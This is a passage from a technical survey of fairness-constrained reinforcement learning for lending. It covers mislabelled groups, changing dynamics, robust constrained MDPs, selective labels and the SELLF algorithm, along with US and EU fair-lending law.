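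The method uses two subroutines, which Eaton and colleagues call oracles. The learner's oracle solves a reinforcement learning problem without constraints. The regulator's oracle takes a number for each state and finds the group with the lowest total. That search is easier than reinforcement learning because it involves no sequence of decisions, but it is essentially the auditing problem that Kearns and colleagues proved hard in the worst case. The guarantees limit the number of oracle calls, not the time each call takes.

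| States | Condition on the groups | Number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Few enough to list | None | Polynomial in the number of states and the logarithm of the number of groups |
| Too many to list | A small separator set exists | Polynomial in the size of that set and the logarithm of the number of groups |
| Too many to list | None | Convergence only in the limit |

A separator set is a collection of example people such that, for any two different groups, at least one of these people belongs to one group but not the other. If membership in each group requires some subset of $d$ attributes, then $d$ examples are enough, each missing a different attribute and having all the others. For instance, the example without attribute 3 belongs to exactly those groups that don't require it. The intersections of race, gender and similar attributes therefore meet the condition.

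The bounds depend on the number of groups only through its logarithm, so adding groups barely changes them, but other quantities can make them enormous. For the case with few states, the published bound on the number of rounds grows as the sixth power of the number of states. With ten states, $C = 25$ and an average regret of 0.1 for the regulator, the bound is two trillion rounds, though such bounds are usually very loose. The learner has to solve a new reinforcement learning problem in each round.

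Eaton and colleagues used the third version in their experiment because it is the simplest, although it can converge exponentially slowly in the worst case. An agent moved around a network whose nodes were divided into three groups by their number of connections. Each step earned the current node's group a reward of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the group. Without a constraint, the agent does best by going to a node in the group with the highest reward and staying there. With a required minimum of 0.04 per step for each group, all three groups reached the minimum after a few rounds.

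With these settings, if travel between nodes took no time, the agent would have to spend 40% of its time in the lowest-reward group and 20% in the middle one to meet the minimum, and its reward would fall from 0.30 to 0.20 per step. In the experiment, raising the minimum further brought the groups' rewards closer together and lowered the total, until all three groups earned the same. But the three groups did not overlap, so the experiment did not test the method on large numbers of intersecting groups.

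Because $V^g$ isn't divided by the size of the group, a common minimum also has to be very low when the groups include intersections. If ten attributes again split the population evenly, one applicant in 1,024 has all ten. Nobody can get more than two loans at the two-round bank, so a common minimum can't exceed $2/1{,}024 \approx 0.002$ loans per applicant. A group with half the population would meet it with only 0.004 loans per head. Making each minimum proportional to the size of the group avoids this.

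### Wrong and missing labels

Even the right list of groups is of limited use if the records put people in the wrong ones. Suppose that a fraction $a$ of the people with label A really belong to B, and a fraction $b$ of those with label B really belong to A. If the errors are random within each true group, and the bank's decisions don't depend on the labels, the measured returns are

$$\tilde J_A = (1-a)J_A + a J_B, \qquad \tilde J_B = b J_A + (1-b) J_B.$$

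Subtracting gives

$$\tilde J_A - \tilde J_B = (1-a-b)(J_A - J_B).$$

If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, the measured gap is 80% of the true one, so a measured gap of 0.2 corresponds to a true gap of 0.25. If half are wrong, the measured gap is zero however large the true gap is.

The error is larger if the bank also uses the labels to make decisions. Suppose the two-round bank has 10% errors in each group and lends to weak first-round applicants with label B with probability $p$. The measured gap is $0.64 - 0.84p$, so the bank needs only $p = 0.52$ to bring it down to 0.2. The loans per head are then as follows:

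| | Label A | Label B | All members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really in A | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.62 |
| Really in B | 0.80 | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| Everyone with the label | 1.52 | 1.32 | |

The true gap is 0.39, almost twice the limit. The bank underestimates how much it has to correct, and its extra loans miss some members of B while helping some members of A. Its average profit rises from 1.10 to 1.13, so it has no financial reason to fix its records.

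More data won't reveal the problem. The certified learner of Satija and colleagues, for example, would estimate the measured gap more precisely and still classify its policy as fair.

If the bank knows the error rates, it can correct for them. When its decisions ignore the labels, it does this by dividing the measured gap by $1-a-b$. This works for acceptance rates in a single round and for returns over any number of rounds, as long as the errors are random within each true group.

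When decisions use the labels, the bank must work out how members of both true groups fare under each label. In this example, it would lend to weak first-round applicants labeled B with probability 0.77 and earn 1.09 per applicant. In general, the problem is no longer a linear program, because members of A and B with the same label and credit record must have the same chance of a loan.

Real errors may not be random, especially if a lender guesses people's groups from information such as their address. Suppose the lender's only mistake is to label a tenth of group B as A, and all of those people are strong applicants. Then 82% of the people labelled A are strong applicants, compared with 33% of those labelled B. Under the unconstrained policy, the measured gap is 0.97 loans per head, although the true gap is 0.80.

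Missing labels can be just as misleading. Suppose the bank has no label for a third of group B, and that these people are all weak. Among those with labels, B gets 1.2 loans per head under the unconstrained policy, so the measured gap is 0.4, half the true one. The bank knows that the people without labels got no loans, but not which group they belong to. The gap is 0.8 if they all belong to B and zero if they all belong to A, and the bank can't narrow this range from its records alone.

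Training on the worst-served users needs no labels, but Hashimoto and colleagues advise against it for loans.

### People who change groups

Decisions can also change which group a person belongs to. Suppose A and B are neighbourhoods, and that weak applicants in B who become strong move to A before round 2. The bank uses its usual fair policy, which lends to weak first-round applicants in B with probability 2/3. People who started in B still get 1.4 loans per person, and those who started in A get 1.6.

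The flow constraints of the linear program remain correct, because they can treat a move between neighbourhoods like any other transition. The formula for the group return $J_z$ fails, because it adds up the benefits to whoever is in group $z$ at the time but divides by the group's share of the population at the start. Of every 100 people who started in B, 20 become strong through a loan and get their second loan in A. The formula credits those 20 loans to A, giving 1.8 loans per head for A and 1.2 for B, so the calculated gap is 0.6 instead of 0.2.

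The mistake also changes which policies look worthwhile. A first-round loan to a weak applicant in B now appears to add one loan to B and half a loan to A. It costs 0.5 and closes the calculated gap by only 0.5, so each unit of gap closed costs 1 instead of 1/3. Refusing strong applicants in A costs the same per unit, so the bank is indifferent between helping group B and levelling down group A. Its average profit falls to 0.9 either way.

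Adding each person's starting group to the state solves this problem if the designer cares about the people who started in B. A designer who cares about the current residents of each neighbourhood should instead divide loans by the number of applications made there. In the example, this gives $1.8/2.2 = 0.82$ loans per application in A and $1.2/1.8 = 0.67$ in B. Xu and colleagues constrain this kind of ratio, and a bank that knows the dynamics can handle the constraint by solving a series of linear programs. But the bank could then improve B's ratio by driving the weakest applicants out of B.

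### Policies that ignore group membership

A group-blind policy, which gives applicants with the same credit record the same chance of a loan whatever their group, can still be unfair. The unconstrained two-round bank is group-blind, and its gap is 0.8. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues cite earlier work showing that removing sensitive attributes from the decision is largely ineffective.

Combining blindness with a fairness constraint works, but the bank then has to lend to every weak applicant in round 1, and its average profit is 1.0 instead of 1.1. The extra loans in A lose money and widen the gap, so each unit of gap closed costs 1/3 of average profit instead of 1/6.

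In return, the policy is less sensitive to badly defined groups and wrong labels. If B again consists of the halves B1 and B2, they get 1.9 and 1.5 loans per person, and group A gets 1.9. So B2 is 0.4 behind A instead of 0.6. The bank needs labels only to measure the gap, so if 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, a measured gap of 0.2 means a true gap of 0.25 instead of 0.39.

A group-blind rule can also favour a group indirectly if it depends on something that differs between groups. Lee and colleagues consider raising an applicant's chance of a loan when the model's prediction is uncertain, which tends to help groups that lenders have excluded in the past. They distinguish this from affirmative action because the rule contains no preference for any group. They also note that US fair lending law has traditionally focused on a model's inputs, which reveal less about a system that learns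 by exploring.

### The law on group-dependent lending

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), allows credit-scoring systems to use age in some circumstances but no other protected characteristic, such as race or sex. It also removes the "effects test", under which a neutral lending rule could be unlawful because of its disproportionate effect on a group. For-profit lenders may still run special programmes for people who would otherwise get no credit, but they may not select participants by race, colour, national origin or sex. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* reports that written arguments in a case against it will continue until 12 January 2027. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending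 Protections*, describes a second lawsuit, filed in October. In the European Union, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6* prohibits discrimination in the conditions for consumer credit but permits different conditions when objective criteria justify them. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the information used to assess creditworthiness should not include special categories of data, such as ethnic origin. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets providers and users of AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, will apply from 2 December 2027 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

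If A and B are racial groups, the American rule appears to prohibit the two-round bank's most profitable fair policy, which lends to some weak applicants in B but to none in A. It is less clear whether the group-blind alternative is legal. The CFPB also prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for protected characteristics if a lender uses them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. A bank that lent to all weak applicants specifically to narrow a racial gap might have to defend that choice, even though credit strength is an ordinary lending criterion. For home loans, a policy's effects may still matter, because the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act allows claims based on disproportionate effects.

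European lenders may have more freedom to use sensitive data to check a model for bias than to decide an individual application. That suits a group-blind policy, which needs group labels to measure the gap between groups but not to make decisions.

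## When the model of the population is wrong or outcomes go unseen

A bank with accurate group records can still exceed its fairness limit if it misjudges how loans change borrowers. The two-round bank lends to weak first-round applicants in group B with probability 2/3 because it expects half of those who borrow to become strong. If none do, group B gets 1.2 loans per person instead of 1.4. The gap is then 0.4, twice the limit, and the average profit is 1.0 instead of 1.1.

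The bank has also underestimated the cost of closing the gap. When nobody improves, a loan to a weak applicant loses 1 and adds only one loan, so closing the gap by one unit lowers average profit by 1/2 instead of 1/6. The bank already earns less than it planned, and the best policy that actually met the limit would earn 0.9, which is another 0.1 less.

In this case the bank could detect the problem from its own records by counting its loans to each group. A learner that raises a penalty on the measured gap would begin to correct the gap without identifying its cause. But the correction would come too late for the first cohort, and it would not work if the bank could not observe the benefit.

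### A simulation of ignored dynamics

Wen and colleagues tested what happens when a bank leaves the dynamics out of its fairness constraint. They used their lending model and fitted the starting credit records to FICO data. The majority group was white, and the minority group, 29% of the population, was Black, Hispanic and Asian. Before each run, the bank made ten trial loans to each majority applicant and seven to each minority applicant, to reflect that lenders have less data on minorities. Wen and colleagues chose these two numbers by hand, along with the bank's aversion to risk and the harm from a refusal ($\tau = 0.1$). Estimating the dynamics would have required data on the same people over time.

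They compared four banks, with a limit of 0.1 on the gap in how often each group gets a loan:

- A race-blind bank maximised its reward without a fairness constraint.
- A bank that ignored the dynamics met the limit for the starting population and assumed that this population would never change.
- A third bank modelled the dynamics.
- A bank that assumed the worst required parity for every population that could possibly arise.

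The last requirement is so strict that the bank has to give everyone the same chance of a loan, because the population could in principle consist of the strongest members of one group and the weakest members of the other.

| Bank | Reward, demographic parity | Gap | Reward, equality of opportunity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 10.43 | 0.42 | 10.43 | 0.37 |
| Ignores the dynamics | 10.41 | 0.14 | 10.43 | 0.11 |
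| Models the dynamics | 10.40 | 0.10 | 10.43 | 0.10 |
| Assumes the worst | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

Ignoring the dynamics led to a gap 40% above the limit under demographic parity, but made little difference under equality of opportunity, which compares only people who were qualified at the start.

The direction of the error depends on the dynamics. If the two-round bank ignored the dynamics, it would count each first-round loan to a weak applicant in B as one loan instead of 1.5. It would lend to all of these applicants, and group B would end up 0.1 ahead, which is within the limit, but the average profit would be 1.05 instead of 1.10. In Wen and colleagues' model, a refusal damages the applicant's record, so a group that starts with weaker records tends to fall further behind. This is probably why a constraint on the starting population was too weak.

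The rewards in the table cannot be ordinary profits, because a run of 50 steps at the published interest rate of 17.3% could earn at most 8.7. At that rate, the bank breaks even when applicants repay 85% of the time, but the average applicant would repay only about 68% of the time. This contradicts Wen and colleagues' statement that they chose a rate at which the average applicant is profitable. With these settings, a bank that has to treat everyone alike does best by lending to nobody and earning zero.

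The most likely explanation is that every figure includes a constant of 10, because the search method weights policies by their reward and needs positive values. If so, the race-blind bank earned 0.43, modelling the dynamics under demographic parity reduced that by 7%, and assuming the worst reduced it to zero. Exploring with a policy that ignores applicants' records, which appeared to lose only a little, would also have lost all of it.

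The bank that modelled the dynamics also planned with the same equations that generated the simulation. A real bank's equations would be partly wrong.

### Requiring the limit under every plausible model

A bank that is unsure of the dynamics can require its policy to be fair under a whole range of models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ as the set of all transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. A robust CMDP looks for the policy with the best worst-case return among those that meet every limit under every model in the set:

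$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} C_i(\pi, P) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $C_i(\pi,P)$ is the expected total of cost $i$ under policy $\pi$ and model $P$.

Suppose the two-round bank knows only that the recovery rate is between 0 and 0.5. The gap is widest at zero, so the bank does best to lend to every weak first-round applicant in B. Its average profit is 1.05 if the true rate is 0.5 and 0.9 if it is zero. If the bank knew that the rate was 0.5, it would earn 0.05 more per applicant.

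Larger robust CMDPs are much harder to solve than ordinary CMDPs. Linear programming and pricing both rely on the average of two occupancy measures also being an occupancy measure. This property fails in a robust CMDP because the worst model changes with the policy. The worst model for profit may also differ from the worst model for fairness, so the bank cannot combine profit and price into a single reward and solve an ordinary MDP.

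*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) showed that gradual improvement can get stuck at a poor policy even with only two possible models. A change that improves the objective in one model can worsen performance on the constraint in the other. If the constraint is added to the objective as a weighted penalty, the two effects can cancel, so that no small change improves the policy.

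Their solution was to work on one aim at a time. The learner picks a target for the objective, reduces whichever is larger, the shortfall from the target or the violation of the limit, and then adjusts the target by bisection. Kitamura and colleagues originally claimed that this always finds a nearly optimal policy, but later withdrew the claim in an erratum. The proof had replaced a minimum over a set with a minimum over its convex hull, which can be lower. For example, let $x$ range from −1 to 1. If $y$ must be either −1 or 1, the largest value of $xy$ is always 1, but if $y$ can also lie in between, $y = 0$ lowers it to 0.

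The erratum also reports a later proof that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. The problem is NP-hard even for rectangular sets, in which the transition probabilities for each state-action pair vary independently of the others.

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, avoid the bisection. Their method minimises

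$$\max\Big\{\frac{C_0(\pi)}{\lambda},\ \max_i\big[C_i(\pi) - d_i\big]\Big\},$$

where $C_0$ is the cost to be minimised, every total is a worst case, and $\lambda$ is a large constant. When the policy violates a limit, the violation dominates and the learner reduces it. Otherwise the learner works on the objective. In four small test problems with $\gamma = 0.9$, the method took between about a quarter and a half of the time that Kitamura and colleagues' method needed.

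Ganguly and colleagues claim that the method finds a policy that meets every limit and is within $\epsilon$ of optimal, in a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. This guarantee is best treated as unsettled because it is hard to reconcile with the NP-hardness result. Each step requires the current policy's worst-case totals, which can be computed efficiently for common rectangular sets, so the method would seem to solve an NP-hard problem efficiently.

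The guarantee also assumes that the optimal policy stays strictly within every limit, but the two-round bank's best policy uses its whole tolerance. A second version drops this assumption, but it allows small violations and needs a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$.

### Robust parity between groups

Both of these methods limit individual costs, so neither deals specifically with parity between groups. Parity can still be written as two cost constraints, one for each direction of the gap, but these may have opposite worst cases.

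Suppose the recovery rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Lending to every weak first-round applicant in B now breaks the limit, because group B would be 0.4 ahead if the rate were 1. The bank could instead lend to weak applicants in B with probability 0.8 in round 1 and 0.2 in round 2. Group A would then be 0.2 ahead if the rate were 0, and group B would be 0.18 ahead if it were 1.

*Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* presents the closest existing method for groups. During learning, the method compares a high estimate of one group's return with a low estimate of the other's on each task, as Satija and colleagues do for a single task. The range between a group's high and low estimates reflects only a shortage of data, whereas an uncertainty set can also allow for changes absent from past data, such as a recession.

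Rectangular sets can be too pessimistic about parity. Suppose the recovery rate is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the bank uses its best group-blind policy, which lends to everyone in round 1 and only to strong applicants in round 2. If both groups have the same recovery rate, the gap is at most 0.24. A rectangular set also includes the case where group A recovers at 0.6 and group B at 0.4, which gives a gap of 0.28. That case may be unrealistic if the uncertainty is mainly about the economy.

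*Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which all the uncertain probabilities depend on a few shared factors. This could rule out such combinations. The paper also describes chance constraints, which need to hold only with a chosen probability. If the two-round bank thought every recovery rate from 0 to 0.5 was equally likely and wanted to meet its limit with 90% probability, it could plan for a rate of 0.05. It would then lend to weak first-round applicants in B with probability 0.95 instead of 1.

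### When people respond to the policy

Robust methods usually assume that one fixed model in the set is the true one. Under performative dynamics, each policy $\pi$ has its own model $P_\pi$, because people react to how the bank treats them. The flow constraints then multiply the occupancy measure by transition probabilities that depend on it, so the fair linear program is no longer linear.

Suppose the share of weak people in group B who apply in round 1 always equals their chance of approval. The bank expects all of them to apply and approves 2/3 of their applications. Only 2/3 of them apply, so group B gets 1.2 loans per head and the gap is 0.4. The bank updates its model with the lower application rate and calculates that it must approve every application. Everyone then applies, and group B ends up 0.1 ahead. After another update, the bank returns to approving 2/3.

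The bank's model fits the latest data each time, but its policy never settles. The right approval rate is about 82%. At that rate, 82% of these people apply and the gap is 0.2. The bank would reach this rate within a few updates if it moved only halfway towards each newly calculated rate.

Palit and colleagues, whose Eutopia simulator has performative dynamics, argue that adding the application rate to the state does not restore a fixed model. The lender cannot observe the rate at which people are inclined to apply, and a group that has stopped applying produces no data. Two policies could therefore look the same in the lender's records while affecting people differently. To repair the model, the state would have to include the policy itself, and the reinforcement learning problem would then no longer be well posed.

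The limit still holds if the uncertainty set is wide enough to include the model that the chosen policy brings about. But the bank has data only from policies it has already used, and that data may be a poor guide to how people would respond to a new one.

### Outcomes the bank sees only for borrowers

A bank can count its loans, but many fairness criteria depend on who would repay, and it learns this only about the people it accepts. Valdrighi and colleagues study this problem of selective labels for equality of opportunity and two other criteria:

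- Qualification parity requires an equal share of people who would repay in each group.
- Accuracy parity requires an equal share of correct decisions, which are loans to people who would repay and refusals of people who would not.

In a hypothetical example, a bank accepts 70% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B, and 90% of the borrowers in each group repay. Of the applicants it rejects, 40% in A and 30% in B would have repaid. Therefore 75% of all applicants from A and 54% from B would repay, a true qualification gap of 21 percentage points. If the bank looked only at its borrowers, it would see a 90% repayment rate in both groups and estimate the gap as zero.

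When equality of opportunity is measured only on accepted people, the gap between groups is always zero, because everyone accepted got a loan. A learner that uses this measure therefore gets no signal to change its policy, however unfair the policy is.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

The bank can instead predict whether each refused applicant would have repaid. Let $Y$ be 1 if a person would repay, $\hat Y$ the prediction and $a$ the decision, with $a = 1$ for a loan. The bank uses the true outcome for borrowers and the prediction for everyone else:

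$$\tilde Y = Y + (1-a)(\hat Y - Y).$$

Let $r_z$ be the share of group $z$ that the bank refuses, and $e_z$ the average of $\hat Y - Y$ among those people. Averaging over the group gives its true qualified share plus $r_z e_z$. Subtracting one group from the other gives the observed gap:

$$\tilde\Delta = \Delta + (r_A e_A - r_B e_B).$$

Suppose the bank predicts that half of the people it refuses in each group would repay. The predictions are too high by 0.1 in group A and by 0.2 in group B, so the observed gap is

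$$0.21 + (0.3 \times 0.1 - 0.6 \times 0.2) = 0.12.$$

The distortion would remain even if the predictions were equally accurate for both groups. If the error were 0.2 in each group, the observed gap would still be 0.06 too small, because the bank refuses twice as many people in B.

For accuracy parity, the distortion has the opposite sign, because overestimating repayment makes refusals look mistaken more often than they are. For equality of opportunity, the distortion scales each group's rate by a factor. In group B, 0.54 of the group would repay, and the bank accepts 0.36 of the group from among them, a rate of 67%. Based on the predictions, 0.66 of the group would repay, so the rate appears to be only 55%.

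| How the bank treats missing outcomes | Qualification gap | Opportunity gap | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Looks only at borrowers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicts that half of refused people would repay | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Assumes that all refused people would default | 0.27 | 0 | −0.03 |

The same predictions make the bank look fairer on one criterion and less fair on another. The assumption in the last row, which Lee and colleagues warn against, makes an opportunity gap of 0.17 appear to be zero.

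### Conditions that limit the true gap

If the observed gap and the distortion are both small, the true gap must be small too. For qualification parity and accuracy parity, Valdrighi and colleagues show that the true gap is at most $\omega$ if

$$|\tilde\Delta| \le \frac{\omega}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad |r_A e_A - r_B e_B| \le \frac{\omega}{2}.$$

For equality of opportunity, they divide each $r_z e_z$ by the share of the group that appears likely to repay, and tighten both limits when the largest of these ratios is high. The largest ratio in the example is group B's, at 0.18, so both limits fall by 18%.

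The bank still does not know $e_z$, because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can estimate the error from past borrowers by giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now refuses. If applicants with a certain credit score make up 20% of refused people but only 5% of past borrowers, each of those borrowers gets a weight of 4. This requires overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant the bank refuses must have had some chance of a loan under an earlier policy.

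Valdrighi and colleagues add a margin for sampling error to the estimate. The margin grows with the average squared weight and shrinks as the number of past borrowers grows. They write that it shrinks with the square root of that number, but in the theorem they adapt, it shrinks with the 3/8 power. At that rate, halving the margin takes more than six times as many borrowers, rather than four times as many.

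With $\bar e_z$ as the resulting upper bound on the error, the condition the bank can check is

$$r_A|\bar e_A| + r_B|\bar e_B| \le \frac{\omega}{2}.$$

With a limit of 0.05 and the refusal rates in the example, the bound could be at most 0.028 if it were the same for both groups. A bank that refuses many people therefore needs very accurate predictions about them.

The proof is incomplete because it bounds the error only from above. Suppose the estimated error in group B is −0.30, with a margin of 0.30. The upper bound is then zero, so group B adds nothing to the sum, even though its true error may well be −0.30. With 60% of the group refused, that error alone could distort the gap by 0.18. The bank can repair the test by also bounding the error from below and using whichever bound is further from zero, but this makes the condition harder to meet.

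### An algorithm and its results

Valdrighi and colleagues turn these conditions into an algorithm called SELLF, which builds on PPO:

1. The policy makes its decisions, and a predictor fills in the outcomes of refused applicants.
2. When the observed gap exceeds $\omega/2$, the algorithm penalises the policy's advantage estimates, as Yu and colleagues' method does.
3. A second penalty applies to large weights, especially in groups with many refusals. It pushes the policy to accept some people who resemble those it refuses.
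4. The predictor trains on past borrowers, reweighted to resemble the whole population.

The second penalty needs careful tuning. In one lending test without it, the largest weight in the disadvantaged group rose above 150, so a single past borrower could greatly affect the estimates. With the strongest penalty tried, the policy accepted too many people and had the largest true gap of all the settings.

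The main tests used three simulations based on real data, each with a limit of 0.05. The lending simulation used equality of opportunity as its fairness criterion, and a loan was profitable if the chance of repayment was above 80%. The bail simulation, based on COMPAS data, used accuracy parity. The third simulation, which modelled the selection of Brazilian students for an exam preparation programme, used qualification parity. The table shows each learner's final total minus the 1,000 units it started with.

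| Learner | Lending: gap | Earned | Bail: gap | Earned | School: gap | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 0.38 | 625 | 0.09 | −1 | 0.15 | 220 |
| Yu and colleagues' method, accepted people only | 0.37 | 627 | 0.06 | −161 | 0.14 | 203 |
| Yu and colleagues' method, all outcomes visible | 0.05 | 157 | 0.08 | −80 | 0.12 | 69 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 | 0.05 | −9 | 0.12 | 132 |
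| SELLF with a cut-off | 0.05 | 326 | 0.02 | −44 | 0.14 | 158 |

In lending, the learner that measured fairness only among accepted people behaved almost exactly like one with no constraint. SELLF met the fairness limit without seeing the missing outcomes, but it earned 61% less than ordinary PPO. The published totals differ by only 23% because they include the starting 1,000.

SELLF also did at least as well on fairness as the learner that saw every outcome, and it earned more in all three simulations. That learner used a different algorithm with its own settings, so its results are not an upper limit on performance. Valdrighi and colleagues trained each method only once and then ran the trained policy ten times, so a second training run might change the ranking.

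SELLF missed the limit in several other tests. When the lending criterion was accuracy parity, its gap averaged 0.07 and grew over time, while ordinary PPO, which had no fairness constraint, had a gap of 0.04. To learn about people who would default, SELLF probably accepted too many of them. When the criterion was qualification parity, every method ended with a gap of 0.42, because the groups started 0.43 apart and lending to people with low scores tended to lower their scores further.

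A bad policy can also have a small fairness gap. In a bail test that used equality of opportunity as the fairness criterion, one constrained method reached a gap of zero by jailing everyone.

### The cost of learning about refused applicants

Overlap requires a bank to sometimes lend to people it expects to default. The last version of SELLF in the table relaxes this requirement by refusing anyone whose chance of acceptance would be below 25%. It often did about as well as the full version, but the theory does not cover it.

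Lee and colleagues point to practical obstacles, citing research suggesting that whether people accept a random procedure as fair depends partly on how familiar it is. A lending algorithm's lottery is unfamiliar. They also cite a study by Kilbertus and colleagues in which policies that explored did not overtake a fixed rule until the fiftieth time step. A lender that makes few rounds of decisions might pay for exploration and never benefit.

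SELLF also assumes that people with the same features always repay at the same rate, which lets it use old loans as evidence about people refused today. If a recession changed those rates, the reweighted records would give the wrong error even with perfect overlap. The method also can't account for people who have stopped applying, because its decomposition covers only accepted and refused applicants. If the people most likely to be refused stop applying, the measured gap can shrink without anyone in the group becoming better off.
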